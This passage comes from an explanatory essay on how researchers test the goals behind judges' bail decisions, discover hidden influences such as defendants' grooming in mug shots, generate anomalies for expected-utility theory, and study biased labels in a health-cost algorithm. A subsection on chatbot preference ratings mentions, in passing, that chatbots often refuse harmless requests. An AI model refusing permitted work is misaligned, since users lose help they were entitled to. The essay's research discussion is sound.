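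Rambachan and Ludwig found that the judges who failed the test underreacted to risk. Their implied beliefs varied less between safe and risky defendants than the real risks did. For example, if the true risks are 10% and 50%, a judge who behaves as if they were 20% and 40% is underreacting. The largest violations all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and most involved black defendants. When the researchers tested only the six middle bands, every judge passed.

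Judges still failed when Rambachan and Ludwig changed how they defined the outcome. When they treated re-arrests and missed court dates as a single outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they let each judge weigh missed court dates, non-violent re-arrests and violent re-arrests in whatever way suited that judge best, at least 20% failed. The results were similar when they redefined the decision as whether to set bail at all, which allows for judges who meant to release someone but misjudged what the person could pay.

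Rambachan used the same data to ask where an algorithm would help. The analysis measured social welfare by missed court dates and detentions, and assumed the least favourable outcomes that the data allowed. For judges who failed the test, letting an algorithm decide only the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases did no worse than letting the judges decide them all, and raised welfare by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case could lower welfare by as much as 25%, depending on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone who would have come to court. So evidence that a judge misreads extreme cases is not a reason to let an algorithm decide the ordinary ones.

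All of this assumes that the judge's payoff depends only on the listed facts, which is the exclusion. Rambachan and Ludwig stress that they test this assumption jointly with the assumption that the judge predicts accurately, so a failure means that at least one of the two is false. Their example of something else that could affect the payoff is family circumstances, such as marriage, which the data do not record but a judge may learn about in court.

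Not every hidden goal would produce the failures they found. Some judges may want to be hard on people with long records. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who depart from a risk tool often do so because they penalise criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool does. But people with long records also tend to be high-risk, so a judge with that goal would jail more high-risk people than flight risk alone could justify. The New York judges who failed made the opposite error of distinguishing too little between high-risk and low-risk defendants.

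A hidden goal could explain that only if it favoured releasing risky people or detaining safe ones. Rambachan and Ludwig specify that the unrecorded circumstance must either raise both a defendant's risk of missing court and the harm the judge sees in jailing them, or lower both. The judge in the opening example, who protected employed defendants although they were slightly riskier, meets this condition. A more realistic case might be a parent caring for small children alone, who may struggle to get to court and whose detention would do unusual harm.

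In the invented example, such a concern explains the judge's decisions only if the threshold is at least 45% for people with earlier missed dates and at most 30% for people without. By the formula for $t$, the judge would then have to regard jail as about 1.9 times as harmful for the first group as for the second. A judge could hold that view about single parents, but it's harder to believe a judge would hold it about everyone who has missed a court date, unless a large share of them have a trait in common that the records leave out.

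### Judges who override an algorithm

The New York judges had only a simple checklist to consult. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain, and who could override the recommendation for any reason. The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of those the algorithm would have released.

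The researchers start from the legal premise that the city's judges must release most defendants while keeping down *pretrial misconduct*, which here means missing court or being arrested again. The law lets judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and officials explicitly tell them not to pursue other objectives, such as penalising a defendant who won't admit guilt. If judges actually follow these rules, an override that raises misconduct without releasing more defendants is a mistake.

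Some overrides reflect only a different view of how many people to release. To exclude these, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they compare that group with the 85% whom the algorithm scores as safest. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any gap comes from ranking people differently.

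Some of the algorithm's 85% were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimate these outcomes by comparing judges. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extend the trend line to a release rate of 100%. The misconduct rate at that point estimates how often defendants below that score would misbehave if all of them were released. They repeat this for a range of scores. Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually needs only a short extension.

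On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 points, and that 10% did better. About 69% would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The overall misconduct rates make this result less surprising. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Since judges released about 83% of defendants, this implies that only about 9% of the people they held would have missed court or been arrested again. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7%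 would change it a lot, but it suggests that the judges as a group were jailing a considerably safer group than the one they released.

Angelova and colleagues then checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing other goals. They found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the others were not giving up accuracy to be fairer in that sense.

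Angelova and colleagues also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. If a judge is lenient to young people out of sympathy, comparing young defendants only with each other removes the effect of that sympathy. Rambachan holds the payoff-relevant facts fixed for the same reason. At least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. However, the checks did not separate defendants by job or family. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges do have forbidden goals, the judges would still fall short of their legal mandate, but misreading risk could no longer explain the whole shortfall.

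### What the better judges do differently

The better judges override the algorithm about as often as the others, and they have similar experience, politics and demographics. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group is loosely defined, since it includes any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Still, the differences between judges are not just luck, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

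Both groups of judges use the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. To see what else they were using, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict each group's decisions from those inputs, much as the bail study had built its "predicted judge". The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' decisions led to more. One would expect this if only the better judges were drawing sound conclusions from facts that the algorithm lacked.

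The better and weaker judges seem to attend to different things. The weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for people with the same risk score. The better judges more often ordered drug and alcohol conditions or supervision. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

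Some of the better judges' advantage may not come from prediction. If a judge orders treatment for an addicted defendant and the treatment works, misconduct falls because the judge changed the defendant's behavior. In the comparison with the algorithm, it would look as if the judge had recognized a safe defendant. This is one reason to treat the evidence on these mechanisms as suggestive, as Angelova and colleagues do.

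Their most revealing result concerns judges who heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The judge was usually not the one who had released that defendant, and the arrest gave almost no information about the other defendants waiting. Yet over the next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones.

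Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a prediction mistake, in which judges overreact to a vivid but uninformative event. The economist Alex Albright suggests that a shocking crime may instead draw public attention to lenient judges, so that releasing the wrong person temporarily does more damage to a judge's reputation. In that case, the judge's incentives would have changed, but perhaps not their beliefs about risk.

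### Blame for visible mistakes

A judge's mistaken release may be reported in the newspaper, but a needless detention is rarely discovered, because no one can observe what the detained person would have done if released (the selective labels problem). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's law to look for signs that this difference in exposure matters to judges.

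Kentucky's court staff already scored defendants from 0 to 24 and told judges by telephone whether the total was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges require no money for release when the score was low or moderate, meaning below 14. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation should have had no effect if judges use an algorithm only to learn about risk, because they already knew the risk level. If a recommendation protects them from blame when a release goes wrong, they should have become more lenient, but only with defendants who scored below 14.

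Judges did become more lenient. Decisions to require no money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases. That figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the score, which had been optional. Albright measured how sharply decisions changed at the line between low and moderate risk, and estimated from this that judges had already been using the score in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among cases near the cut-off of 14. Albright also looked at people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, since judges could have learned little from their scores. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

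This is good evidence that judges were responding to more than information about risk, but weaker evidence that they were trying to avoid blame. Albright's model assumes that judges try to avoid only harm to their reputations, but a judge who thought it right to follow the legislature's wishes, or who found it quicker to agree than to give a reason, would have behaved the same way. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability, and supports that reading with anecdotes, such as New York judges who told the courtroom that the law had forced them to release people.

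Elections vary the pressure on judges more cleanly, because their timing doesn't affect whether a particular defendant will come to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared judges who faced competitive partisan elections with colleagues who did not. The study covered 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. Just before the vote, those 17 became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards.

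The timing fits a judge who wants to avoid bad publicity before an election. A judge might instead pay more attention to the algorithm then because they are taking more care, which would be a change in effort rather than goals. But if greater care had improved decisions, misconduct should have fallen, and it barely changed. No algorithm trained on missed court dates has avoiding bad publicity in its objective function, and few people would want to add it.

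McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out what such a fear does to decisions. In their model the judge wants what the algorithm's designer wants, with one addition. If the judge departs from the recommendation and the decision turns out badly, the judge suffers an extra cost, which could be an audit, a public backlash or a private sense of loss. In the notation used above, with an extra cost of $\Delta$ for releasing someone against advice and $\Delta'$ for jailing someone against advice, the judge's threshold becomes

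$$t_{\text{detain advised}} = \frac{a}{a+b+\Delta}, \qquad t_{\text{release advised}} = \frac{a+\Delta'}{a+b+\Delta'}$$

If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, the judge's threshold without a recommendation is 40%. With an extra cost of 3 in each case, the threshold drops to 25% when the algorithm recommends detention and rises to 62.5% when it recommends release. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 35% after taking account of the algorithm's advice and everything said in court. Without the extra cost, the judge would release the defendant. With it, the judge follows a recommendation to detain even though what happened in court was reassuring, and so wastes the private information that was the reason for having a judge.

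McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm recommend an action less often if judges are afraid to reject it, and make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation gives the judge less information but makes it easier to act on what only the judge knows. The model is theoretical, and how often the algorithm should withhold a recommendation depends on how reluctant judges are to reject one, which nobody has measured directly.

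If judges follow advice to protect themselves, the Philadelphia experiment is harder to interpret, but this is less of a problem for the New York test, even though the judges there had a checklist that recommended for or against release. A judge afraid to go against the checklist would have a lower threshold for jailing defendants with bad scores and a higher one for defendants with good scores. Because the checklist roughly tracked risk, such a judge would jail risky people more readily and safe people less readily than flight risk alone would justify, which is the opposite of what the judges who failed Rambachan's test did.

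## Mug shots: using an algorithm to discover what sways judges

Every test so far began with an influence researchers had already thought of, such as fear of violence, racial balance or a judge's reputation. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) changed the label, which is the outcome the algorithm is trained to predict, to look for influences that nobody had thought of.

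The bail algorithms learned to predict what a defendant would do, but the algorithm in this study learned to predict the judge's decision, coded as 1 for jail and 0 for release. Anything that influences judges and shows up in the data will improve that prediction, whether it is a legal reason, a private sympathy or a prejudice. The "predicted judge" in the New York study worked the same way, but it used only court records. Ludwig and Mullainathan added photographs and wanted to know what the algorithm had learned from them.

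Changing the label also removes the selective labels problem, because every defendant receives a decision and so no label is missing. The problem returns if we ask whether the judges' decisions were right.

### Predicting the judge from a photograph

The arrests were made between January 2017 and January 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. The county sheriff publishes a mug shot of each person arrested. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained their algorithms on 22,696 cases and report results for 9,604 others, in which judges jailed 23.3% of defendants. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the article, and the main findings held in those cases too.

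They built two models. One used boosted trees, as in the New York study, to predict detention from the charge, criminal record, age and sex. The other was a convolutional neural network, an algorithm designed for images, that received only the pixels of the mug shot.

To measure how well each did, they used the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant has a higher predicted probability of detention than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The two models together scored 0.780 and the photograph alone scored 0.625, so the photograph alone achieves

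$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5} = 44.6\%$$

of the improvement over guessing. By another common measure, the share of variation explained, the figures are 0.11 for both models and 0.03 for the photograph, or about 27%. This is the basis for the claim that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in detention.

Both models together explain only about 11% of the variation in judges' decisions, and the face explains about 3%. Part of that 3% isn't new information, because a photograph usually shows whether the defendant is a man or a woman, which the other model already used.

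Even so, the differences between defendants are large. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photo-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was 4.8 points. Few people would have expected the photograph to show the larger gap, though the comparison favours it somewhat. The photo-based score was built to separate jailed from released defendants, and only its top and bottom quarters are compared, whereas the type of offence is a single yes-or-no fact.

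Ludwig and Mullainathan are careful to say that this finding is about judges. Claiming that a face reveals who will commit a crime would revive phrenology.

### Ruling out what people already knew

To check whether the network's predictions merely reflected race, sex or some other familiar influence, the researchers paid online workers to rate the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had already linked to how people judge faces: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. These ratings, together with age, sex and race, accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the predictions, and most of that came from sex. When the researchers held all these factors constant, the link between the network's prediction and the judge's decision weakened by only about a tenth.

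Because a list of known influences can leave something out, Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked people to guess the judges' decisions. They reasoned that a guess would draw on everything a person senses about a face, including things the person can't put into words. Each participant saw 50 pairs of mug shots, matched on sex, race and age, and picked the defendant more likely to have been jailed. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer and learned the right answer after every pair. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Controlling for these guesses as well as the known influences barely changed the network's predictive power.

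The network had therefore detected something that ordinary people could not see. The researchers could not see it either, because what the network learned is spread over a vast number of individually meaningless parameters.

### Morphing: making the difference visible

A standard tool for such problems is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried it on a network trained to predict age, it highlighted nearly the whole face. Saliency maps also don't show the direction of an effect, so a map could show that the jaw matters but not whether a wider or a narrower jaw makes detention more likely.

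Comparing real mug shots of high-scoring and low-scoring defendants doesn't work well either, because two real faces differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to detention. The researchers needed pairs of faces that differed only in what the network was using. They made them by *morphing*, or altering one face step by step to raise or lower its predicted probability of detention.

Changing the pixels directly produces something that no longer looks like a face, because almost all combinations of pixels are not faces. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of algorithms in which one produces synthetic images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. As each improves against the other, the synthetic images become realistic. The first algorithm, the generator $G$, turns a list of numbers $z$ into a face $G(z)$, and nearby lists give similar faces.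 If $m$ is the predicted probability of detention, each small step of the morph can be written as

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z))$$

The gradient $\nabla_z$ is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step changes $z$ rather than the pixels, so the result is always a face the generator can produce. In one example, the predicted chance of detention for the same synthetic man rises from 13% to 41%.

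The researchers tested this method on age, where they knew the answer, before using it on detention. They morphed faces to look older, told participants only that the faces in each pair differed in some hidden way, and gave them feedback. Participants chose the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions of the difference mentioned age or hair colour.

For detention, 54 participants each saw 50 morphed pairs. They started near chance, as others had with real mug shots, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. The researchers then asked them to describe the difference. Nearly 40% said that one face was better groomed, using descriptions such as tidier, cleaner or more recently shaved.

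Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided naming the feature themselves because of what they call the Rorschach test problem. Researchers who look at morphed faces may read their own ideas into them, as people do with ink blots. If many strangers independently describe the same feature, it is probably in the images.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that the network was using grooming, so another 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale without seeing any morphs. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted probabilities of detention. But grooming ratings are subjective, and two people rating the same photograph agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14. The main results use an average of about eleven ratings per photograph, which reduces the noise but still leaves much of it.

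### Holding one feature fixed to find another

Grooming explained only a small part of what the network had learned. To find more, the researchers needed faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. They couldn't ask people to rate every intermediate image, since one morph takes hundreds of steps. Instead, they trained a new network on pairs of real defendants, one jailed and one released, who had the same grooming rating and similar skin tone. Because grooming didn't distinguish the two, the network had to rely on other differences.

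When 52 new participants saw morphs made with the second network, about 22% of their comments referred to how wide, round or full the face was. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this feature "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants with heavier faces.

| Groups compared | Difference in detention rate |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarters of the network's prediction | 20.4 points |
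| Men and women | 10.2 points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 points |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 points |
| Violent and non-violent charges | 4.8 points |
| Darkest and lightest quarters of skin tone | 4.3 points |

The evidence is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. The link between heavy faces and release hardly changes when the researchers hold constant everything else they measured, including people's guesses and grooming. The link between grooming and release falls by about half and becomes only marginally significant. Together, the two new features and all the known ones explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what sways judges in a photograph remains unidentified. The researchers say the procedure could continue, but they stopped after two rounds.

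The procedure also has limits that more rounds would not remove. The morphs can show only features that the generator has learned to draw, and participants can't name a feature unless they already have a concept for it.

### Did anyone in the courts already know?

Online workers rarely watch bail hearings, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. These practitioners mentioned criminal records, misunderstandings of the law and judges' neglect of social circumstances. None of them mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race.

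The practitioners were much better than the online workers at guessing decisions from real mug shots. Over 360 guesses, they did about as well as the network. Combining their guesses with the network's predictions explained about as much as the sum of what each explained alone (0.034, against 0.0165 and 0.0166). The combination would have added very little if both had relied on the same cues, so the practitioners were evidently using mostly different ones. When the researchers asked what about a defendant's looks might matter, a few did mention grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

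This is reasonable evidence that the features weren't common knowledge, though it comes from 15 people, and no judges were asked.

### Testing whether looks cause detention

Well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways besides their looks, such as having more money or fewer problems with drugs or mental illness. The researchers had people rate the mug shots for signs of mental illness and poverty, and they used drug charges as an indicator of addiction. Both features still predicted detention with these measures held constant. But the ratings capture only problems that are visible in a photograph.

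Money is a particular concern because the study's label is an imperfect proxy for the judge's decision. The study counts a defendant as released if the judge required no money or if the defendant posted cash bail within three days. A defendant whom the judge was willing to release, but who couldn't raise the money, counts as jailed. If well-groomed defendants tend to have wealthier families, grooming would predict release, as the study found, even if judges never looked at the defendants.

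A laboratory experiment avoids that problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked online participants to act as judges and choose which of two defendants to detain. They randomly morphed the synthetic faces towards more or less grooming, or towards heavier or lighter features, and randomly assigned charges and criminal records. Better grooming was therefore not correlated with a shorter record or a richer family. Participants also could not be swayed by a defendant's confidence or manner of speaking, which might go with good grooming in a real court.

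Participants were more likely to detain people with worse records, so they seem to have taken the task seriously. They were also more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. Changing a defendant's grooming had about the same effect as changing their predicted re-arrest risk by 4 percentile points, and changing facial heaviness had about the same effect as a change of 6 percentile points.

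So these features can affect a person's decision about whom to detain. This doesn't establish that they affect judges, because the participants were not judges and nobody went to jail. A morph may also change more than the intended feature of a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle whether the features affect judges. They suggest varying the screen size in courts where defendants appear by video, or helping some defendants tidy up before their hearings.

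### A goal, a cue to risk or an error

If judges do respond to defendants' faces, they might be using them to assess risk, which is their job. They might also be pursuing a goal they have never stated, or just making a mistake.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested the first possibility by comparing the judges' response to faces with their response to risk. When a defendant's photo-based prediction was 10 points higher, judges were about 7.0 points more likely to jail that person. When predicted re-arrest risk was 10 points higher, they were about 6.1 points more likely to do so. If judges cared about faces only as a sign of risk, a 10-point difference in the photo-based prediction would have to go with a difference in re-arrest of

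$$10 \times \frac{0.6963}{0.6103} \approx 11.4 \text{ points}$$

Among released defendants, the actual difference was 6.1 points. By this calculation, risk could explain a little over half of the judges' response to faces, but not the rest.

Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how often the jailed defendants would have been re-arrested. Faces might be a much better guide to risk among them than among released defendants. But Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated that faces would have to be nearly five times better to explain the judges' decisions. Re-arrest rates would then differ by 59 percentage points between jailed defendants with typical high-scoring and low-scoring faces, while the gap between people arrested for felonies and for lesser offences is only 7.8 points. Since practitioners didn't recognise the pattern either, Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude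 that it reflects judges' errors and not a well-understood sign of risk.

The half that risk might explain is uncertain. It may be an overestimate, because police decide whom to arrest, and if they too react to people's looks, unkempt defendants will be re-arrested more often without committing more crimes. But the comparison leaves out missed court dates, which the law allows judges to consider. If unkempt defendants are also more likely to miss court, perhaps because some have nowhere to live, their faces carry more legitimate information than the calculation includes.

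The step from "not risk" to "error" is weaker still, because judges may have goals other than predicting risk. A judge might jail a dishevelled man on a cold night because he appears to have nowhere to sleep. Another might jail the same man after wrongly taking his beard for a sign of danger. The two decisions would look identical in the data. Telling judges about the pattern might help distinguish them, since a judge who had been making an error would presumably want to correct it, whereas a judge with a reason would defend the decision. The study does not include such a test.

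An algorithm's designer needs to know whether the discovery reflects a goal or an error, because a real but unstated goal might belong in the objective function and an error does not. An algorithm trained to imitate judges would reproduce their errors too, so predicting a decision maker's choices well is no evidence that an algorithm has captured the decision maker's goals.

### Searching for choices that break a theory

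The mug-shot procedure starts with no theory of what judges want. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) instead uses an algorithm to find choices that contradict a given theory of what people want. It calls each contradiction an *anomaly*, a minimal set of examples that the theory cannot explain together.

Their test case is expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Under the theory, a person assigns a value, or utility, to each possible payoff, multiplies it by the payoff's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais constructed an anomaly by intuition. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a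 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the preference should not change if the theory is right.

Mullainathan and Rambachan replace Allais's intuition with a neural network trained on real choices. They then set up a game between the theory and an opponent, the falsifier. The falsifier proposes a set of menus $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each offering two lotteries, and the network $\hat f$ predicts how often people would choose each lottery. The theory replies with whichever of its permitted choice rules $f$ fits those predictions best:

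$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), \hat f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every rule the theory allows and $\ell$ measures how badly a rule fits. If even the best rule leaves an error, the falsifier has found a candidate anomaly. A second procedure, similar to the mug-shot morphs, searches for changes to a menu that should make no difference according to the theory but do alter the network's prediction.

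Rambachan's test of the New York judges has a similar form. If a judge released one group of defendants who often missed court and jailed another who would rarely have missed it, the two groups together are an anomaly for the theory that the judge predicts accurately and applies one threshold.

In one of the generated anomalies, the first menu offers $7.17 for certain or a gamble with a 78% chance of $8.98 and a 22% chance of $6.71, and a person takes the certain $7.17. In the second menu, the safer option is better, paying either $7.17 or $8.04, and the gamble is worse, with its chance of $8.98 down to 51%. The person now chooses the gamble. No set of utilities in which more money is better can explain both choices.

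That example came from a simulated person who distorts probabilities as prospect theory, a rival account from psychology, describes. The researchers then used more than a million real decisions by 14,711 online workers. They trained their network on 8,831 menus, and it predicted choices on 1,000 others considerably better than expected utility theory did. They used it to generate 881 anomalies involving lotteries with two payoffs. In 753 of these, the network predicted that people would choose a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative. The other 128 were reversals, and 72 of them shared the structure of the example above, a structure the researchers believe no one had described before. Lotteries with three payoffs produced another 1,982 anomalies.

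An anomaly generated this way is only a prediction about what people will choose. To test 60 of them, the researchers recruited just over a thousand people and paid them according to the outcome of a lottery they had chosen. About 11% of choices violated the theory on one group of two-payoff anomalies, 8.5% on the group that includes the example, and 7.2% on three-payoff lotteries. In other researchers' experiments with real money, about 16% of choices showed the Allais pattern and 8.3% of people showed a related one, the certainty effect. The rates for the new anomalies are therefore in the same range as those for the famous ones, though towards the lower end.

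Here too, a departure from the theory could be a preference or a mistake. Mullainathan and Rambachan calculated how often people who follow expected utility theory would have to choose the wrong lottery by accident to produce these results. The median error rate required for each group of anomalies was between 4.5% and 13.7%, and for some individual anomalies the required rate was nearly 20%. Carelessness could plausibly explain the lower rates, but nearly 20% is high for people who are being paid.

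### Finding hypotheses in text

Many decisions leave a record in words rather than pictures, such as case notes, job applications or speeches. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to text in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They start with a collection of documents and an outcome for each one, such as how many people clicked on a headline, and look for concepts in the text that predict the outcome.

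A language model first turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The individual numbers, like pixels, usually mean nothing to a person. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learns to rebuild each embedding with only a few of its many features active at once. This limit tends to make each feature stand for one recognisable concept. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares documents in which a selected feature is strongly active with documents in which it is absent, and describes the difference in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

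The language model does the naming that online participants did with the mug shots. Ludwig and Mullainathan had suggested that such models might one day do this. Using a model is much cheaper, but it loses the check of many strangers independently seeing the same thing.

Movva and colleagues planted known patterns in artificial data, and their method recovered them more accurately than the alternatives did. On real data, in tasks such as explaining how Republicans' and Democrats' speeches in Congress differ, it found about twice as many statistically significant patterns while using between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power of other recent methods based on language models.

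Sparse autoencoders have produced a series of negative results in other uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most of these results come from trying to detect or control concepts that are already known, for which other tools may work better. They say sparse autoencoders are well suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. The argument is plausible, though it comes from the group that developed the text method.

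In a search through thousands of features, some will also match the outcome by luck. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore generates hypotheses on a large scale and formally tests them on the same scale. Patterns can also cancel out. If judges responded to remorse one way in drug cases and the opposite way in violent cases, a search over all cases together might find nothing. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers specify conditions such as case type before the features are selected. Researchers have to suspect which conditions matter, but they do not need to know the pattern in advance.

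### What people reward when they rate chatbots

Researchers can use the same method to study the choices people make to train an algorithm. Companies that build chatbots often show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train the chatbot to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. The raters' choices help determine the objective function, so whatever sways the raters will shape the chatbot, including influences that neither they nor the company would endorse.

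*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tried to summarise such choices as a short list of written principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. It distinguishes between what a set of ratings can measure and what the raters preferred. For example, if the two answers in each pair always have the same tone, the ratings can't show whether people like that tone.

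Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the predictable pattern in raters' choices. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten in each of the six datasets it covered. One example of such a feature is whether an answer has several paragraphs and headers. The organisations that collected these ratings wanted to measure broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a preference for headers may mean the ratings measure something other than what was intended. Headers may also make answers easier to read.

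Most worryingly, Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, tend to vote against answers that refuse a request, often in favor of toxic content. When the researchers reversed the labels on the harmful examples and trained on the corrected data, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

The researchers could identify which feature influenced the votes, but that repair also required them to decide for themselves which votes should count. A person who votes against a refusal may want the harmful content, in which case the vote reflects a real goal that the researchers overrode for the sake of others. Or the person may have learned that chatbots often refuse harmless requests, and so treat any refusal as a sign of a poor answer.

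Raters also disagree with one another. Using a dataset called Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues predicted each rater's choices better when they gave that rater separate weights on the more subjective features than when they used one set of weights for everyone. A chatbot trained on the pooled votes therefore learns an average of the raters' goals, which may not match what any one of them wanted.

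## Health-care costs as a measure of medical need

The bail studies could treat their label as roughly right because New York law specifies the outcome that judges should predict. Hospitals that want to find their neediest patients have no direct record of medical need, so someone has to choose a substitute.

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used.

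Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would benefit most. To find them, a hospital would have to know how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid that problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need. The maker of this algorithm measured need by a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The score therefore uses need as a proxy for benefit and spending as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how well spending reflects need.

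### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

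At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The researchers calculate that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

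As a forecast of spending, though, the score treated both groups about equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. If $s$ is the score, $C$ the cost, $H$ the number of illnesses and $E$ an average, then

$$E[C \mid s, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid s, \text{white}], \qquad E[H \mid s, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid s, \text{white}]$$

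Both can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients who are equally ill. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons insured Black patients might still get less care, including difficulties with transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' biases. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

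### Two patients with the same illnesses

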